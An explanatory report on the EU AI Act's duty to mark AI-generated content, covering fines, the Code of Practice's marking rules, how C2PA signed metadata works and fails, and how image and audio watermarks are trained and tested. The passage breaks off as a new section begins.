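| Start-up, turnover €2 million | The lower | €60,000 |
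| EU institution, body or agency | Fixed maximum | €750,000 |

Before the Omnibus, the small mid-cap in the table would have faced a maximum fine of €15 million, five times as much. For a start-up with almost no revenue, the maximum fine may be lower than the cost of building a robust watermark and a public detector. Fines alone therefore give such a company little reason to comply, but authorities can also order it to correct the system and, under EU product rules, can ultimately restrict or withdraw a non-compliant product.

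All these figures are upper limits. Authorities must consider how serious the infringement was, how long it lasted, whether it was intentional or negligent, and how far the company cooperated. They may also reduce a fine if the provider has carried out commitments under the Code.

The law punishes unmarked output less severely than the practices it bans outright. On the day the transition ended, a ban took effect on AI systems that create sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) puts the maximum fine for breaking that ban at €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, more than twice the maximum for unmarked output.

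### The first months of enforcement

The Commission and the national authorities have had their enforcement powers since 2 August 2026, but not every country was ready to use them. Member states were supposed to designate their authorities by August 2025, but in March 2026 Niestadt still listed delays in doing so among the main problems in applying the Act. In the text published in the Official Journal of the European Union in July, lawmakers gave the late creation of national authorities as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. They did not give this reason for delaying the marking duty, although marking depends on the same authorities.

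If a country has no working authority, a complaint about a local photo app may lead to no action. The largest chatbots are less affected, because the AI Office supervises their providers directly.

By 5 December 2026, the duty had applied to providers of older systems for only a few days. Even a prompt investigation would take longer, since the provider has the right to see the case against it and respond. Only systems placed on the market from August onwards could have been in breach for more than a few days.

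The AI Office's work on general-purpose models suggests how it may enforce the marking duty. According to CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expected these to intensify after August 2026. Those discussions concern a different part of the Act, but the Omnibus allows a similar dialogue before the Office orders a provider to change its system. If the Office takes this approach to marking, outsiders won't see much of its early work, because it has to publish its decisions on violations and binding commitments but not the discussions that precede them.

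## What does the Code of Practice ask providers to do?

The Code of Practice asks providers to put two kinds of mark on most files, one kind on longer chat replies and none on very short replies. This is more specific than Article 50(2), which gives an authority investigating a provider little guidance for judging whether the provider's marks are good enough.

### Who wrote it

The European Commission says that six independent experts, appointed by its AI Office, wrote the Code through three rounds of consultation. Kalina Bontcheva chaired the working group on marking, with Dino Pedreschi and Christian Riess as vice-chairs. A second group wrote the section on labels for deployers. According to the Commission, participants included providers of generative systems, developers of marking techniques, associations of deployers, civil society organisations and academics. Many had a direct interest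 in the outcome, since providers would have to pay for the marks and developers of marking techniques could hope to sell them.

The Code was written quickly. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board adopted Code of Practice* (2026), drafting began on 5 November 2025. The first draft came out on 17 December, the second on 5 March 2026 and the final text on 10 June.

### How the marking rules changed

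*First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, by Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, was the most demanding draft. It required several layers of marking, plus fingerprinting or logging where those fell short. Providers would have had to record every step in making a file, including the steps people carried out. For text, they would have had to offer a signed certificate that a user could show as proof that the system wrote it.

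The first draft also covered open-weight models, which anyone can download. It would have required their developers to train a watermark into the weights, so that systems built on the model would also carry it. According to the draft's glossary, the security of such a watermark is inherently limited because its secret key is released with the model, at least implicitly.

By March, Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) had made voluntary any measures they thought went beyond the Act. But their *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* also added a requirement for a second, publicly readable watermark in images, audio and video. It would have shown people which provider's detector to use if the metadata was gone. In the final text, this public watermark is only one of several ways to meet the Code's interoperability rules.

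| Subject | December 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers of marking | Several, no number given | At least two | At least two, but one for free-form text and closed products |
| Fingerprinting or logging | Required where other marks fall short | Optional | Optional |
| Very short text | No exemption | No watermark if it would be unreliable | No watermark below 200 tokens |
| Signed certificate for text | Required | Encouraged | Dropped |
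| Marking built into the model | Required of model developers | Encouraged | Encouraged |
| Record of all editing steps | Required | Encouraged | Encouraged |
| Marking techniques from other companies | Allowed if they comply | Allowed if the supplier adheres to the Code | Allowed, but the provider stays responsible |

Most of these changes made the Code easier to follow, and some fixed rules that could not have worked. The March draft required two layers of marking for all output, including chat replies, which have no file to hold metadata. The loss of the certificate probably matters little for preventing deception, because a student who passes off a chatbot's essay as their own would never have shown anyone the certificate.

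### "Will", "encouraged" and "may"

The wording of each measure shows how binding it is. "Will" introduces something signatories must do and authorities will monitor. "Encouraged" introduces a recommendation. "May" either permits an optional extra, such as fingerprinting, or lets the provider choose how to carry out a measure.

According to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026), signatories have to accept a whole section rather than choose individual measures, so an image company cannot promise metadata and leave out the watermark.

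Bontcheva and colleagues describe the "will" measures as those a signatory needs to meet to comply with Article 50(2) and (5), and the European Commission maintains that the Code imposes no obligations beyond the Act. Some measures, however, seem to go further. For example, signatories must forbid users to tamper with metadata, but Article 50(2) contains nothing about terms of use. A provider that marked its content very well but did not forbid tampering would break its commitment under the Code, but probably not the law.

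### Which marks go on which content

Bontcheva and colleagues apply the two-layer rule to images, audio, video and containerised text, which is text inside a structured file such as a PDF.

| Output | Signed metadata | Watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Image, audio or video file | Required | Required |
| Containerised text | Required | Required from about 200 tokens |
| Free-form text of about 200 tokens or more | Not possible | Required |
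| Free-form text under 200 tokens | Not possible | Not required |
| Output that cannot leave a closed physical product | One layer is enough | One layer is enough |

The Code requires the metadata to record whether AI generated or manipulated the content, and to include a digital signature and, if the system has access to the time, a timestamp. It encourages providers to add the names of the system and the company and, for edited content, the type of edit, such as the removal of an object. Providers should leave private and commercially sensitive details out of the metadata. They must keep the signing key secret unless the setting makes this impossible, as it may when the generator runs on the user's own computer.

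The same text may need one mark or two, depending on how the system outputs it. If a chatbot displays a long answer in its window, a watermark is enough. If the user exports that answer as a Word document, the provider has to add signed metadata too. Web pages are hard to classify because most website text arrives in HTML files, and the glossary lists HTML files as an example of containerised text but text on a website as an example of free-form text.

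A closed physical product, such as the car navigation unit in the Commission's example, may use a single layer of marking only if its output is mainly instructive. If that layer is metadata, the Code's robustness requirement does not apply.

### The 200-token rule

Two hundred tokens is usually about 150 English words. Bontcheva and colleagues chose this threshold because current techniques can watermark text of that length with at least basic reliability, and they expect the threshold to fall as methods improve. Above it, a provider has to apply the watermark even if it is less reliable than in a very long text. For now, the provider may restrict the detector for free-form text to verified experts.

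Free-form text shorter than 150 words carries neither metadata nor a watermark. Many product reviews, social media posts and scam messages are that short, so much of the text people use to deceive others can go unmarked even if the provider follows the Code.

The exemption for short text is also legally uncertain, because Article 50(2) covers text of any length. The Guidelines exclude short outputs, but their examples are single words, captions, button labels and the like, and a court might not treat a complete 140-word letter the same way. The threshold is also imprecise. Models divide text into tokens differently, so the same paragraph can fall above the threshold in one system and below it in another.

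### Keeping marks in place

The measures also cover marks that content already carries when it enters a system. If somebody uploads a picture with signed metadata to an AI editor, the editor's provider must make best efforts to keep that metadata. The provider may change or replace it if needed to keep the information accurate, and exceptions apply for purposes such as security audits and research. The provider does not become responsible for another company's mark.

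Signatories must also prohibit the deliberate removal of metadata in their terms of use or documentation. For open-source systems, they need only tell users that leaving metadata in place is good practice. The March draft applied the ban to all marks, but the final Code does not require providers to forbid users from removing watermarks. It does bar signatories from selling or promoting tools made to circumvent metadata or watermarks. The Code encourages but does not require signatories that run online platforms or search engines to preserve metadata there.

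A provider may add fingerprinting or logging to improve its results or make detection cheaper. It may store only its system's outputs, and Bontcheva and colleagues state that this option is not a general commitment to keep users' prompts.

A provider that uses marks from the model's developer or a specialist company may also rely on that company's documentation and test results. Model developers and marking companies can sign the provider section as well, although Article 50(2) does not bind them in those roles.

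### Proving that another technique is as good

A signatory can depart from the two-layer rule if it proves to the authorities that another technique, or a single technique on its own, performs at least as well on all four qualities. The March draft required the proof to rest on independently verified benchmarks. The final text refers to recognised evaluation methods and benchmarks, and allows documented internal tests until these exist.

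It is unclear whether providers can already use this route. Bontcheva and colleagues write that signatories will be able to do so "in the future", which suggests that they must wait for benchmarks. But the permission to rely on internal tests appears in the same paragraph, and a recital calls for common benchmarks only "where available". A provider could reasonably argue that it may replace its two layers now based on its own tests. This would be risky, because the authority can review those tests and the Code starts from the premise that no single technique is yet sufficient for most files.

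### How providers test the four qualities

Signatories have to achieve the four qualities with their combined marks, so metadata that disappears in a screenshot is acceptable if the watermark survives.

A solution counts as effective if the people who check an item can access the result and understand it. Providers may run panel studies to test this, but they don't have to.

To test reliability, the provider runs its detector on its own marked output and on other content, which may include the output of other AI systems. The provider first measures the detector's accuracy on unaltered items, then how that accuracy varies with the items' length, size, diversity and subject matter. The March draft also required results broken down by entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the model's output is at each step. Those results would have been useful for text, because watermarks are hard to detect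 where the next word is nearly certain.

The final text is also less exact about errors. In March, Bontcheva and colleagues asked for both the false-positive rate, the share of unmarked items that the detector wrongly reports as marked, and the false-negative rate, the share of marked items that it misses. The final Code asks for measures "such as the error rate", and its glossary defines that rate as the probability of wrongly classifying content as AI-generated or manipulated. Read literally, this definition covers only false positives, so a detector that missed nine marks out of ten could still get an excellent score. That can't be the intended meaning, since providers also have to test their own marked output, but the earlier wording was better.

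Robustness has two parts. The marks first have to withstand ordinary processing, such as:

- compression, screenshots and the replacement of words with synonyms
- cropping, rotation, paraphrasing and translation into another language and back
- printing and scanning, playing and re-recording sound, or filming a screen

Detection should also still work after local changes, for example if somebody blurs a face before submitting a picture.

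The second part concerns deliberate attacks, such as removing a mark or copying one onto content that the system did not produce. The provider decides which attacks are plausible for its content and measures whether its detector can identify tampering. This measure suits forged marks better than removed ones, because a successful removal may leave nothing to examine. The March draft had a more direct measure, the share of attacks that succeed, but the final text leaves it out.

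For interoperability, providers have to use an established open standard for metadata now and make their watermark detectors work with others by 2 February 2027.

The Code sets no numerical threshold for any of these tests, so a provider could call a false-positive rate of either 1% or 0.01% "low" without contradicting it. In a million unmarked photographs, a detector would wrongly report marks in 10,000 at a rate of 1% and in 100 at 0.01%.

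Providers have to test their marks and detectors before launch and regularly afterwards, in conditions that represent real use. They can choose whether to involve outside experts. As long as companies use internal benchmarks, their results may not be comparable. But market surveillance authorities can demand the documentation and access to the marks and detectors, which would let them run their own tests.

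### A different reading of the same four words

Thomas Souverain's *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe*, which appeared a month before the first draft, tries to turn the four qualities into measurable criteria for text watermarks. Its criteria match the Code's for only some of the qualities, which shows how much room the Act leaves for interpretation.

The Code and Souverain define reliability similarly. Souverain calls a watermark reliable if a detector can find it with sufficient statistical confidence. Both definitions of robustness cover erasing and forging a mark, but Souverain's also covers changes to the model itself, such as further training, that may make the watermark harder to detect. The Code's tests deal with changes to the content. This difference matters most for open-weight models, which other people routinely modify.

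Souverain and the final Code differ most on effectiveness. Souverain interprets it as the quality of the model's output, together with how easy and cheap the watermark is to implement. The first draft of the Code similarly called for solutions that were efficient and cheap and did not spoil the content. The final Code defines effectiveness by whether people can use and understand the detector, and none of its four tests measures whether the watermark makes the text worse. The final definition fits Article 50(2) better, because the Article requires the technical solution to be effective, not the model, and treats cost separately as a limit on what providers must do. Providers also have commercial reasons to protect the quality of their output.

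Interoperability was the least developed of the four requirements in research. Souverain proposed comparing all marking methods on the same criteria, testing them in everyday use, and combining the information they provide. The Code aims more practically to let people find a mark whichever company's system made the content.

Souverain concluded from the existing literature that no type of text watermark yet satisfies all four criteria. There was too little evidence to rate interoperability, but every type involved trade-offs among the other three. For instance, making some watermarks harder to forge also makes them easier to erase. This supports the Code's general case for combining marks. Yet the Code accepts a watermark alone for free-form text, the content Souverain studied. The justification must be that the Act requires the four criteria to be met only as far as technically feasible.

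### What a signature is worth

The law firm Reed Smith (2026) reports that the Commission found the Code adequate on 8 July 2026 and the AI Board did so on 9 July. These findings give following the Code more legal value as a way to demonstrate compliance, but they leave the Code voluntary. The Commission can go further and approve a code through an implementing act, which would give it general validity in the EU.

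Signatories can expect simpler inspections and fewer requests for information or access, and they may receive leniency over fines. As of 18 November 2026, the European Commission (2026) listed 103 signatories to the provider section.

Signatories get these benefits only if they follow the Code. Even full adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so an authority can still investigate a signatory whose marks don't work. A company can withdraw its signature by letter, but it then loses the benefits. The measures may change, because the AI Office plans to review the Code at least every two years.

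The European Commission confirms that refusing to sign the Code is not in itself a breach, but a provider that does not sign has to document its measures and explain how they satisfy the Act.

A provider that has not signed the Code might add digitally signed metadata to its images but no watermark. It would then have to explain how people could still identify an image as AI-generated after a screenshot removes the metadata, or show that a watermark would be infeasible or too expensive. Either would be difficult for the provider of an ordinary image generator, given that the Code treats combining metadata with a watermark as feasible for companies of every size.

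## How does signed metadata work?

The Code requires providers to add signed metadata to most AI-generated files, using an established open standard. The most prominent such standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, the industry body that maintains it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) traces the coalition to two earlier projects, Adobe's Content Authenticity Initiative and Project Origin, from the BBC and Microsoft. Apps show C2PA records to users as Content Credentials. Cameras and photo editors use the same format as AI generators, so a record may instead contain the history of a genuine photograph.

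In the basic design of the C2PA specification, software writes statements about a file, ties them to the file's content with a hash, and protects the result with a digital signature. C2PA (2026) published version 2.3 of the specification in January and version 2.4 in April.

### Hashes and signatures

A hash is a short number that software computes from a file. SHA-256, one of three hash functions that C2PA allows, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash. Changing one pixel gives a completely different hash, although it should barely change a fingerprint. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash.

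A hash alone does not stop a forger, who can alter the picture and replace the old hash with a new one. A digital signature prevents this. The signer has a secret private key and a matching public key that anyone may have. Software uses the private key to compute a signature from the data. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that the signature matches exactly those data and was made with the private key. Signing does not encrypt anything, so the record remains readable.

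### What the generator writes into the file

When an image generator saves the picture of the flooded railway station, it also builds a record, which C2PA calls a manifest:

1. It writes statements about the picture, known as assertions. One gives the picture's origin, and others may hold a thumbnail or technical details.
2. It computes a hash of the file and adds it as a further statement. This hash leaves out the space reserved for the record, because a record cannot contain a hash of itself.
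3. It computes a hash of each statement and lists these hashes in a summary, the claim.
4. It signs the claim with the provider's private key.
5. If possible, it asks an independent timestamping service to confirm when the signature existed.
6. It embeds the finished record in the image file.

The one signature protects both the claim and the statements. If somebody changes a statement, its hash no longer matches the one in the claim. If they then change the claim to match, the signature is no longer valid.

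Under C2PA, the signer is responsible for "created" assertions but not for "gathered" ones, which the software took from elsewhere, such as from user input. A provider that wants to take responsibility for its AI declaration has to make it a "created" assertion.

Under C2PA's guidance for implementers, every standard record must show whether the software created the file or opened an existing one for editing. If it created new content, a field called digitalSourceType must declare the type of source. For the station picture, the value is a web address ending in "trainedAlgorithmicMedia", which comes from a vocabulary kept by the IPTC, a standards body for the news media. Because the value is fixed, any C2PA reader can recognise it and translate it into a notice such as "made with AI". The same field can identify a single edit by AI, so it also suits the manipulated content that Article 50(2)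 covers.

### Certificates, trust lists and timestamps

A public key does not show who owns it. The signer therefore adds a certificate, in which a certificate authority confirms that the key belongs to a particular company or product. The authority signs the certificate with its own key. A higher authority may have certified that key in turn, and so on up to an authority that the checking software already trusts. Secure websites and signed PDFs rely on the same type of certificate (C2PA, 2025).

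Anyone can make a certificate in any company's name, so the software that checks records has to be told which authorities to trust. C2PA introduced an official trust list in January 2024. The open-source library documented in Docs.rs' *c2pa 0.80.2* returns "Valid" for an intact record and "Trusted" only if the certificate also leads back to an authority on the trust list. An intact record signed with a self-made certificate is therefore "Valid" but not "Trusted".

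Certificates expire, and an authority can revoke one early if somebody steals the key. Without a timestamp, a record stops being valid when either happens. To keep older records usable, a timestamping service signs the time together with the provider's signature, which shows that the signature existed while the certificate was valid. C2PA recommends a timestamp from an independent service but does not require one. It also lets signers enter a time from their own clock, which nobody else confirms. The Code's wording on timestamps seems to allow either kind.

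### A crop and a second record

Suppose a magazine's picture editor opens the station image in a C2PA-enabled editing program and crops it. The crop changes the file, so the generator's hash no longer matches. The program therefore adds a second record with its own signature and a hash of the cropped picture. The new record lists the original as an "ingredient", and the program keeps the generator's record alongside it.

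A reader's checking software starts with the newest record. It verifies the signature and certificate, compares each statement with its hash in the claim, and compares the cropped picture with the recorded hash. It can then check whether the generator's record is intact, but not whether that record ever matched the uncropped picture, because the full picture is no longer available. According to C2PA's plain-language explainer, the editing program has to check that match when it imports the picture and store the result. The reader therefore relies on the editing program for this check.

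C2PA lets later software remove some statements from an earlier record, for example to protect a photographer's location, as long as it notes the removal. The software may not remove the statement that lists how the file came about, which contains the AI declaration. The declaration can still be lost, however, because the specification only recommends carrying earlier records over. It also allows software to delete the link to an ingredient, and the ingredient's record is then removed too if nothing else refers to it. The Code's best-efforts rule for existing metadata is stricter than the specification.

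The result of the check depends on what has happened to the picture:

| What happened | What the check reports |
|---|---|
| Nothing has changed since the crop | The record is valid, and trusted if the signer's certificate leads to the trust list |
| Somebody changed one pixel without adding a record | The picture does not match the hash in its newest record |
| Somebody rewrote the AI declaration | The statement does not match its hash in the claim |
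| The signer used a home-made certificate | The record is intact, but the signer is not trusted |
| Somebody took a screenshot | There is no record to check |

The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Validating manifests* gives the error code "assertion.dataHash.mismatch" for the changed pixel. The signature on the record may still be valid, since the record itself is unchanged. The error does not show what changed in the picture, so removing a speck of dust produces the same code as replacing a face. Copying the record from an AI image into a genuine photograph would also produce it. A reader can therefore treat the file's AI declaration as a clue, but the check no longer ties it to the picture.

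A chain can also pass validation despite a gap. If somebody crops the picture in a program that does not support C2PA and a colleague then signs it in one that does, the colleague implicitly vouches for the crop, even though no record describes it.

*Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) notes that if a picture has no signed metadata, its origin is undetermined. It may be a photograph from an ordinary camera or an AI image that has lost its metadata.

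### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature shows that the record came from the holder of a particular key and that nobody has altered it since. If the hash also matches, the same is true of the parts of the file it covers. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) stresses that these checks don't show whether the record's statements are true. A company with a trusted certificate could sign the station picture as a photograph, and the check would succeed. A C2PA camera pointed at a screen showing the picture would correctly sign the resulting image as one it had captured.

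C2PA intends this limit. Its principles rule out judgements about whether the information in a record is good or bad, and leave readers to decide whether to believe the signer. That works fairly well for a mark under Article 50(2), since the provider of a generator is well placed to know that its system made a picture and has little reason to lie. It works less well for proving that a picture is genuine, since the signer may have a lot to gain from a false statement.

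Even an honest AI provider may sign a file that AI did not generate. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the company's Content Credentials indicate that its Claude models processed a file, and people also use Claude to convert files they made themselves. To know whether AI generated such a file, a reader has to check what the record contains as well as who signed it.

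The signer is normally the maker of the software or device, not the person using it. The core specification does not cover personal identity, although extensions do. A provider can therefore declare that content is AI-generated without recording who typed the prompt.

### How a record gets lost, and how to find it again

Converting a file to another format can remove its record, as taking a screenshot does. A program that turns a PNG into a JPEG writes a new file, and if it does not support C2PA, it will probably leave the record out. Copying the old record over would not help much, because the new file contains different bytes and the hash would not match. The converter has to add a new record, as the editing program did after the crop. Some older image formats, such as BMP, have no place for a record at all. Anthropic also lists re-saving a file as a cause of loss, and *Data Governance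 for Generative and Agentic AI* lists most ways of uploading a file as another.

C2PA's solution is for the generator's provider to store a copy of the record in an online database, called a manifest repository, and embed a watermark with an identifier in the picture's pixels. When a reader submits a screenshot of the station, software reads the identifier and fetches the record from the repository. Software can also find the record from a fingerprint of the picture, which doesn't require changing the picture. C2PA calls a record that people can recover this way a durable Content Credential.

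The recovered record is weaker evidence than the original one. The screenshot's bytes differ from the original file's, so the hash cannot confirm the match, and the reader has to rely on the watermark or fingerprint instead. C2PA notes that fingerprints are not statistically unique, and *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* reports that attackers can craft content that matches somebody else's record. If the record contains a thumbnail, the reader can at least compare it with the screenshot. Someone also has to pay to keep the repository online.

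*Trustworthy synthetic visual media* argues that metadata and a watermark are most useful together when the watermark links to the fuller metadata record, and less useful when both only indicate that AI made the image. The Code requires both layers on an image but not a link between them, so a provider can comply with a watermark that reveals AI origin after a screenshot but cannot be used to recover the date or editing history. A valid signature does not resolve a contradiction between the two layers.

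C2PA also has a way to attach a record to free-form text, which the Code treats as unable to carry metadata. Software can write the record into the text as invisible Unicode characters. Changing one letter breaks the match with the hash, and a program that filters out unusual characters would delete the whole record, so a watermark is still needed.

### Signing on the user's own computer

A generator that runs in a data centre can sign images there, without giving users access to the private key. A generator that runs offline on a user's laptop has to sign on the laptop. Because the user controls that machine, they may be able to extract the key. They could then sign any picture in the provider's name, and the signature would pass verification.

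A secure chip can make the key very hard to copy, but the chip signs whatever the software sends it, so an attacker who controls the software doesn't need the key. Signing over the internet has a similar weakness. The provider's server needs only the claim, which contains hashes, so the picture can stay on the laptop, but then the server cannot check the picture it is signing for. The Code's exception to its rule on secret keys allows for this difficulty.

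Cameras and phones have the same problem. Buchanan reported in *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (2026) that people who gain full control of their own phone can make a camera app with C2PA's highest security rating sign any file they choose.

For the marking duty, a stolen or misused signing key matters mainly because it lets people pass off AI images as camera photographs. Removing an AI mark doesn't require a key, since anyone can delete the metadata.

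### Failures in practice

After Adam Horshack showed that a Nikon camera could sign an AI-generated image, Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) found that Adobe's checking tool still reported the signature as valid months later. Another tool reported it as invalid, and neither reported the revocation.

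The C2PA specification makes checking for revocation optional, to protect privacy. The only method it permits is an online query about an individual certificate, which can reveal to the certificate authority whose files someone is viewing. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that downloading a complete list of revoked certificates instead would protect privacy better.

Their security analysis found other weaknesses. An attacker can replace a record's timestamp without detection because nothing in the signed data refers to it. The hash also does not cover every part of some files. For example, Google's Pixel 10 Pro leaves location data outside the hash, and the researchers changed the location in one of its photographs without causing an error in the tool they used. C2PA would answer that the signer is not responsible for location data outside the signed statements, but a viewer who sees a location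 next to a valid signature is unlikely to know that.

False dates and locations matter a great deal to a newspaper or a court, and Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on C2PA yet for journalism or legal evidence. Two other findings are more serious for AI marks. Different tools sometimes gave contradictory results for the same picture, including on whether AI had made it. Records can also fail verification as they age. An image from a pilot project of Arizona's Secretary of State passed the check in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file had not changed. The researchers attribute such failures partly to expired certificates. Although C2PA describes timestamped records as verifiable indefinitely, a provider that wants its marks to last should test old files as well as new ones.

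C2PA runs a conformance program that certifies products. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026*, the program ensures that implementations behave consistently and predictably. But Golaszewski and colleagues found contradictory results even among certified tools. They explain that certification relies largely on what companies report about themselves, and that the source code isn't examined. Their test results are better evidence here than the program's stated purpose. C2PA version 2.3 and the Pixel 10 Pro incorporated some of their suggestions, but they say version 2.4 addressed none of their remaining concerns.

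## How are images, audio and video watermarked?

Signed metadata disappears in a screenshot, so the Code also requires a watermark in the pixels, sound samples or video frames. Providers can add the watermark to finished content or change the generation process so that the content comes out already marked.

Two methods from 2023 made marking during generation prominent, both for diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step. Stable Signature retrains the part of the model that produces the final pixels, so that every picture carries a fixed string of bits. Tree-Ring hides a pattern in the starting noise, and its detector runs the generation process backwards to estimate that noise. This takes a lot of computing, which Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, count as a drawback because they expect social networks and search engines to check for watermarks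 far more often than generators add them.

Gowal and colleagues at Google chose to watermark images after they are generated, because the company runs many generative models and keeps replacing them. A separate marking step works with all of these models, while a watermark tied to one model would need its own detector. Marking a finished image always alters it slightly. Some methods that work during generation cause no loss of quality, but they can make a model's output less varied.

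### Training two networks together

Most current systems for finished content use two neural networks. The encoder takes a picture and a message, which is a string of bits, and produces a faint pattern. Software then adds the pattern to the picture:

marked picture = original picture + strength × pattern

The decoder sees only the marked picture, not the original, and estimates each bit of the message.

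Developers train the two networks together. In each round, the encoder marks a picture. Software then alters the picture at random, for example by cropping, darkening or compressing it, and the decoder tries to read the message from the altered copy. The training procedure then adjusts both networks to reduce the decoder's errors while keeping the pattern hard to see. Because the decoder reads altered copies, the encoder learns to put the pattern where it will survive such edits.

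Training relies on calculating how a small change to each pixel would affect the decoder's errors, but the rounding in JPEG compression breaks that calculation. *Pixel Seal* (Souček, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) compresses the picture as usual but does the calculation as if compression had changed nothing.

A watermark that is harder to see is usually easier to destroy, and a longer message makes a watermark both easier to see and easier to destroy. When Souček and colleagues required a faint watermark from the start of training, the networks learned nothing, and the decoder got only half the bits right, no better than chance. They now start with an easily visible but robust watermark and gradually fade it, while training a third network to distinguish marked images from originals.

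*Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) measured these trade-offs on 85 images. After ordinary JPEG compression, Pixel Seal's decoder read 99.8% of the bits correctly at the default strength and 90.7% at half that strength. For ChunkySeal, whose message is four times as long, the figure was 93.4% overall but 78.9% on the set with the smallest images, which have fewer pixels for each bit.

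### SynthID-Image

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Image had marked more than ten billion images and video frames by October 2025. Its decoder outputs a score for whether a watermark is present and, separately, the message the watermark carries, which can distinguish between generators or customers.

Gowal and colleagues found automated measures of picture quality unreliable, so they rely heavily on human judgement. During development, team members compare the original and marked versions side by side and try to pick the marked one. The target is a success rate between 40% and 60%, which is close to chance. Outside raters see only one version and look for flaws.

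Logos, pixel art and smooth colour gradients are hard to watermark because they have little texture to hide a pattern in. Gowal and colleagues suggest that a provider can leave nearly uniform images unwatermarked. That makes sense as engineering, but the Code's two-layer rule has no exception for such images, so a signatory would have to justify omitting the watermark on grounds of feasibility.

A provider can improve its detector at any time, but the detector still has to recognise every version of the watermark the provider has used, because pictures already in circulation keep their original watermark.

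The published results are for SynthID-O, a variant that Google offers to partners, carrying a 136-bit message. Gowal and colleagues applied 30 kinds of edit to 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard research collection. They set the detector's threshold to give an average false-positive rate of 0.1% under the most severe edits. SynthID-O detected 99.98% of marked photographs after edits of random strength and 99.72% after the most severe ones. The best competing system, Watermark Anything (WAM), detected 90.62% and 83.37%.

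These results are excellent, but the system's own developers ran the test and chose the edits. Outsiders need a partnership with Google to repeat the test. A false-positive rate of 0.1% would also be too high for a platform that checks millions of pictures.

### How many bits have to match?

Many systems use the embedded message itself to detect the watermark, without a separate detection score. The provider puts the same message into everything it generates, and the detector counts how many decoded bits match it. The decoder also returns bits for an unmarked image, but these match the message only by chance.

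Suppose the message has 48 bits and the detector accepts 41 or more matches. If each bit from an unmarked picture is like a fair coin flip, all 2⁴⁸ possible strings, about 281 trillion, are equally likely. The detector accepts those with at most seven wrong bits. There are about 73.6 million strings with exactly seven wrong bits, 12.3 million with six, and fewer for each smaller number, which adds up to 87.8 million. The false-positive rate is therefore

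$$P=\frac{1}{2^{48}}\sum_{i=41}^{48}\binom{48}{i}\approx 3.1\times 10^{-7}$$

or about 3 in 10 million. A platform that checked a billion unmarked pictures would get about 310 false reports. Accepting 40 matches would make the rate about five times as high.

The same threshold determines how many marked pictures the detector finds. If each bit has a 90% chance of being correct after an edit, independently of the others, about 90% of marked pictures still reach 41 matches. If that chance is 80%, only about 23% do. The share of correct bits, which many papers report, is therefore a poor substitute for the true-positive rate.

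Longer messages tolerate more damage at the same false-positive rate. To keep that rate at or below one in a million, Kazempourradi and colleagues require 30 of 32 bits to match (94%), 74 of 100 (74%), or 167 of 256 (65%). A 16-bit message cannot meet this limit, because even a perfect match happens by chance once in 65,536 cases.

Researchers disagree about the assumption that bits read from unmarked images behave like fair coin flips. Souček and colleagues see it as an advantage, because it gives a false-positive rate without extensive tests on unmarked images. Gowal and colleagues warn that real bits usually don't behave this way, and they set their threshold from unmarked images instead. Kazempourradi and colleagues found that Pixel Seal's bits followed the coin-flip pattern closely. But they had only 85 unmarked images, and finding no false positives among them is still compatible with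 a rate as high as 4.2%. They calculate that confirming a rate below 0.1% would take 3,688 unmarked images with no false positives. A large provider can easily run a test of that size, so it has little reason to rely on the formula alone.

The formula also assumes that the detector checks for only one message. If a provider gave each of 1,000 business customers a different 48-bit message and its detector accepted any of them, the false-positive rate could rise to about 3 in 10,000.

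A detector that accepts any valid message can produce far more false positives. TrustMark, an open image watermark, includes extra bits that let its decoder correct errors, and the decoder reports a watermark whenever the correction succeeds. Correction sometimes succeeds on random bits, so the decoder can report a watermark in an unmarked image. Kazempourradi and colleagues tested four versions of each unmarked image, and TrustMark's variants reported a watermark in at least one version of 5.9% to 15.3% of the images. When they compared the same decoded bits with one expected message, they found no false matches.

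### AudioSeal and its successors

AudioSeal, an open system from Meta, uses the same kind of network pair for sound. Its training accounts for masking, in which a loud sound hides a quieter one, so the watermark can be stronger where listeners are less likely to hear it. The detector checks each short stretch of a recording separately, which helps if somebody inserts one cloned sentence into a genuine interview. AudioSeal's message has only 16 bits, so detection relies on the share of stretches that appear marked.

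Kazempourradi and colleagues tested it on 40 speech clips and six pieces of music. After MP3 compression at 128 kilobits per second, the decoder read 99.7% of the bits correctly. The detector found no watermark in the 46 unmarked clips, but with so small a sample, the false-positive rate could still be as high as 7.7%.

An audio watermark's frequency range affects whether it survives a phone call. AudioSeal's streaming version puts most of its signal between about 4 and 6 kilohertz. Traditional phone lines cut off sound above roughly 4 kilohertz, and when a test simulated that cutoff, the decoder did no better than chance. The base version keeps its signal mainly below 2 kilohertz, and its decoder still got 99.9% of the bits right. The base version is therefore the better choice for a company whose cloned voices might be used in scam calls.

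Neural codecs, a newer problem for watermarking, compress sound into a short series of codes, from which a neural network rebuilds it. The rebuilt version can sound much the same but lose the faint details that carry a watermark. *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026) points out that current audio generators are built around such codecs, which makes this rebuilding one of the most likely alterations to AI-generated sound.

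Several proposals from 2026 try to solve this:

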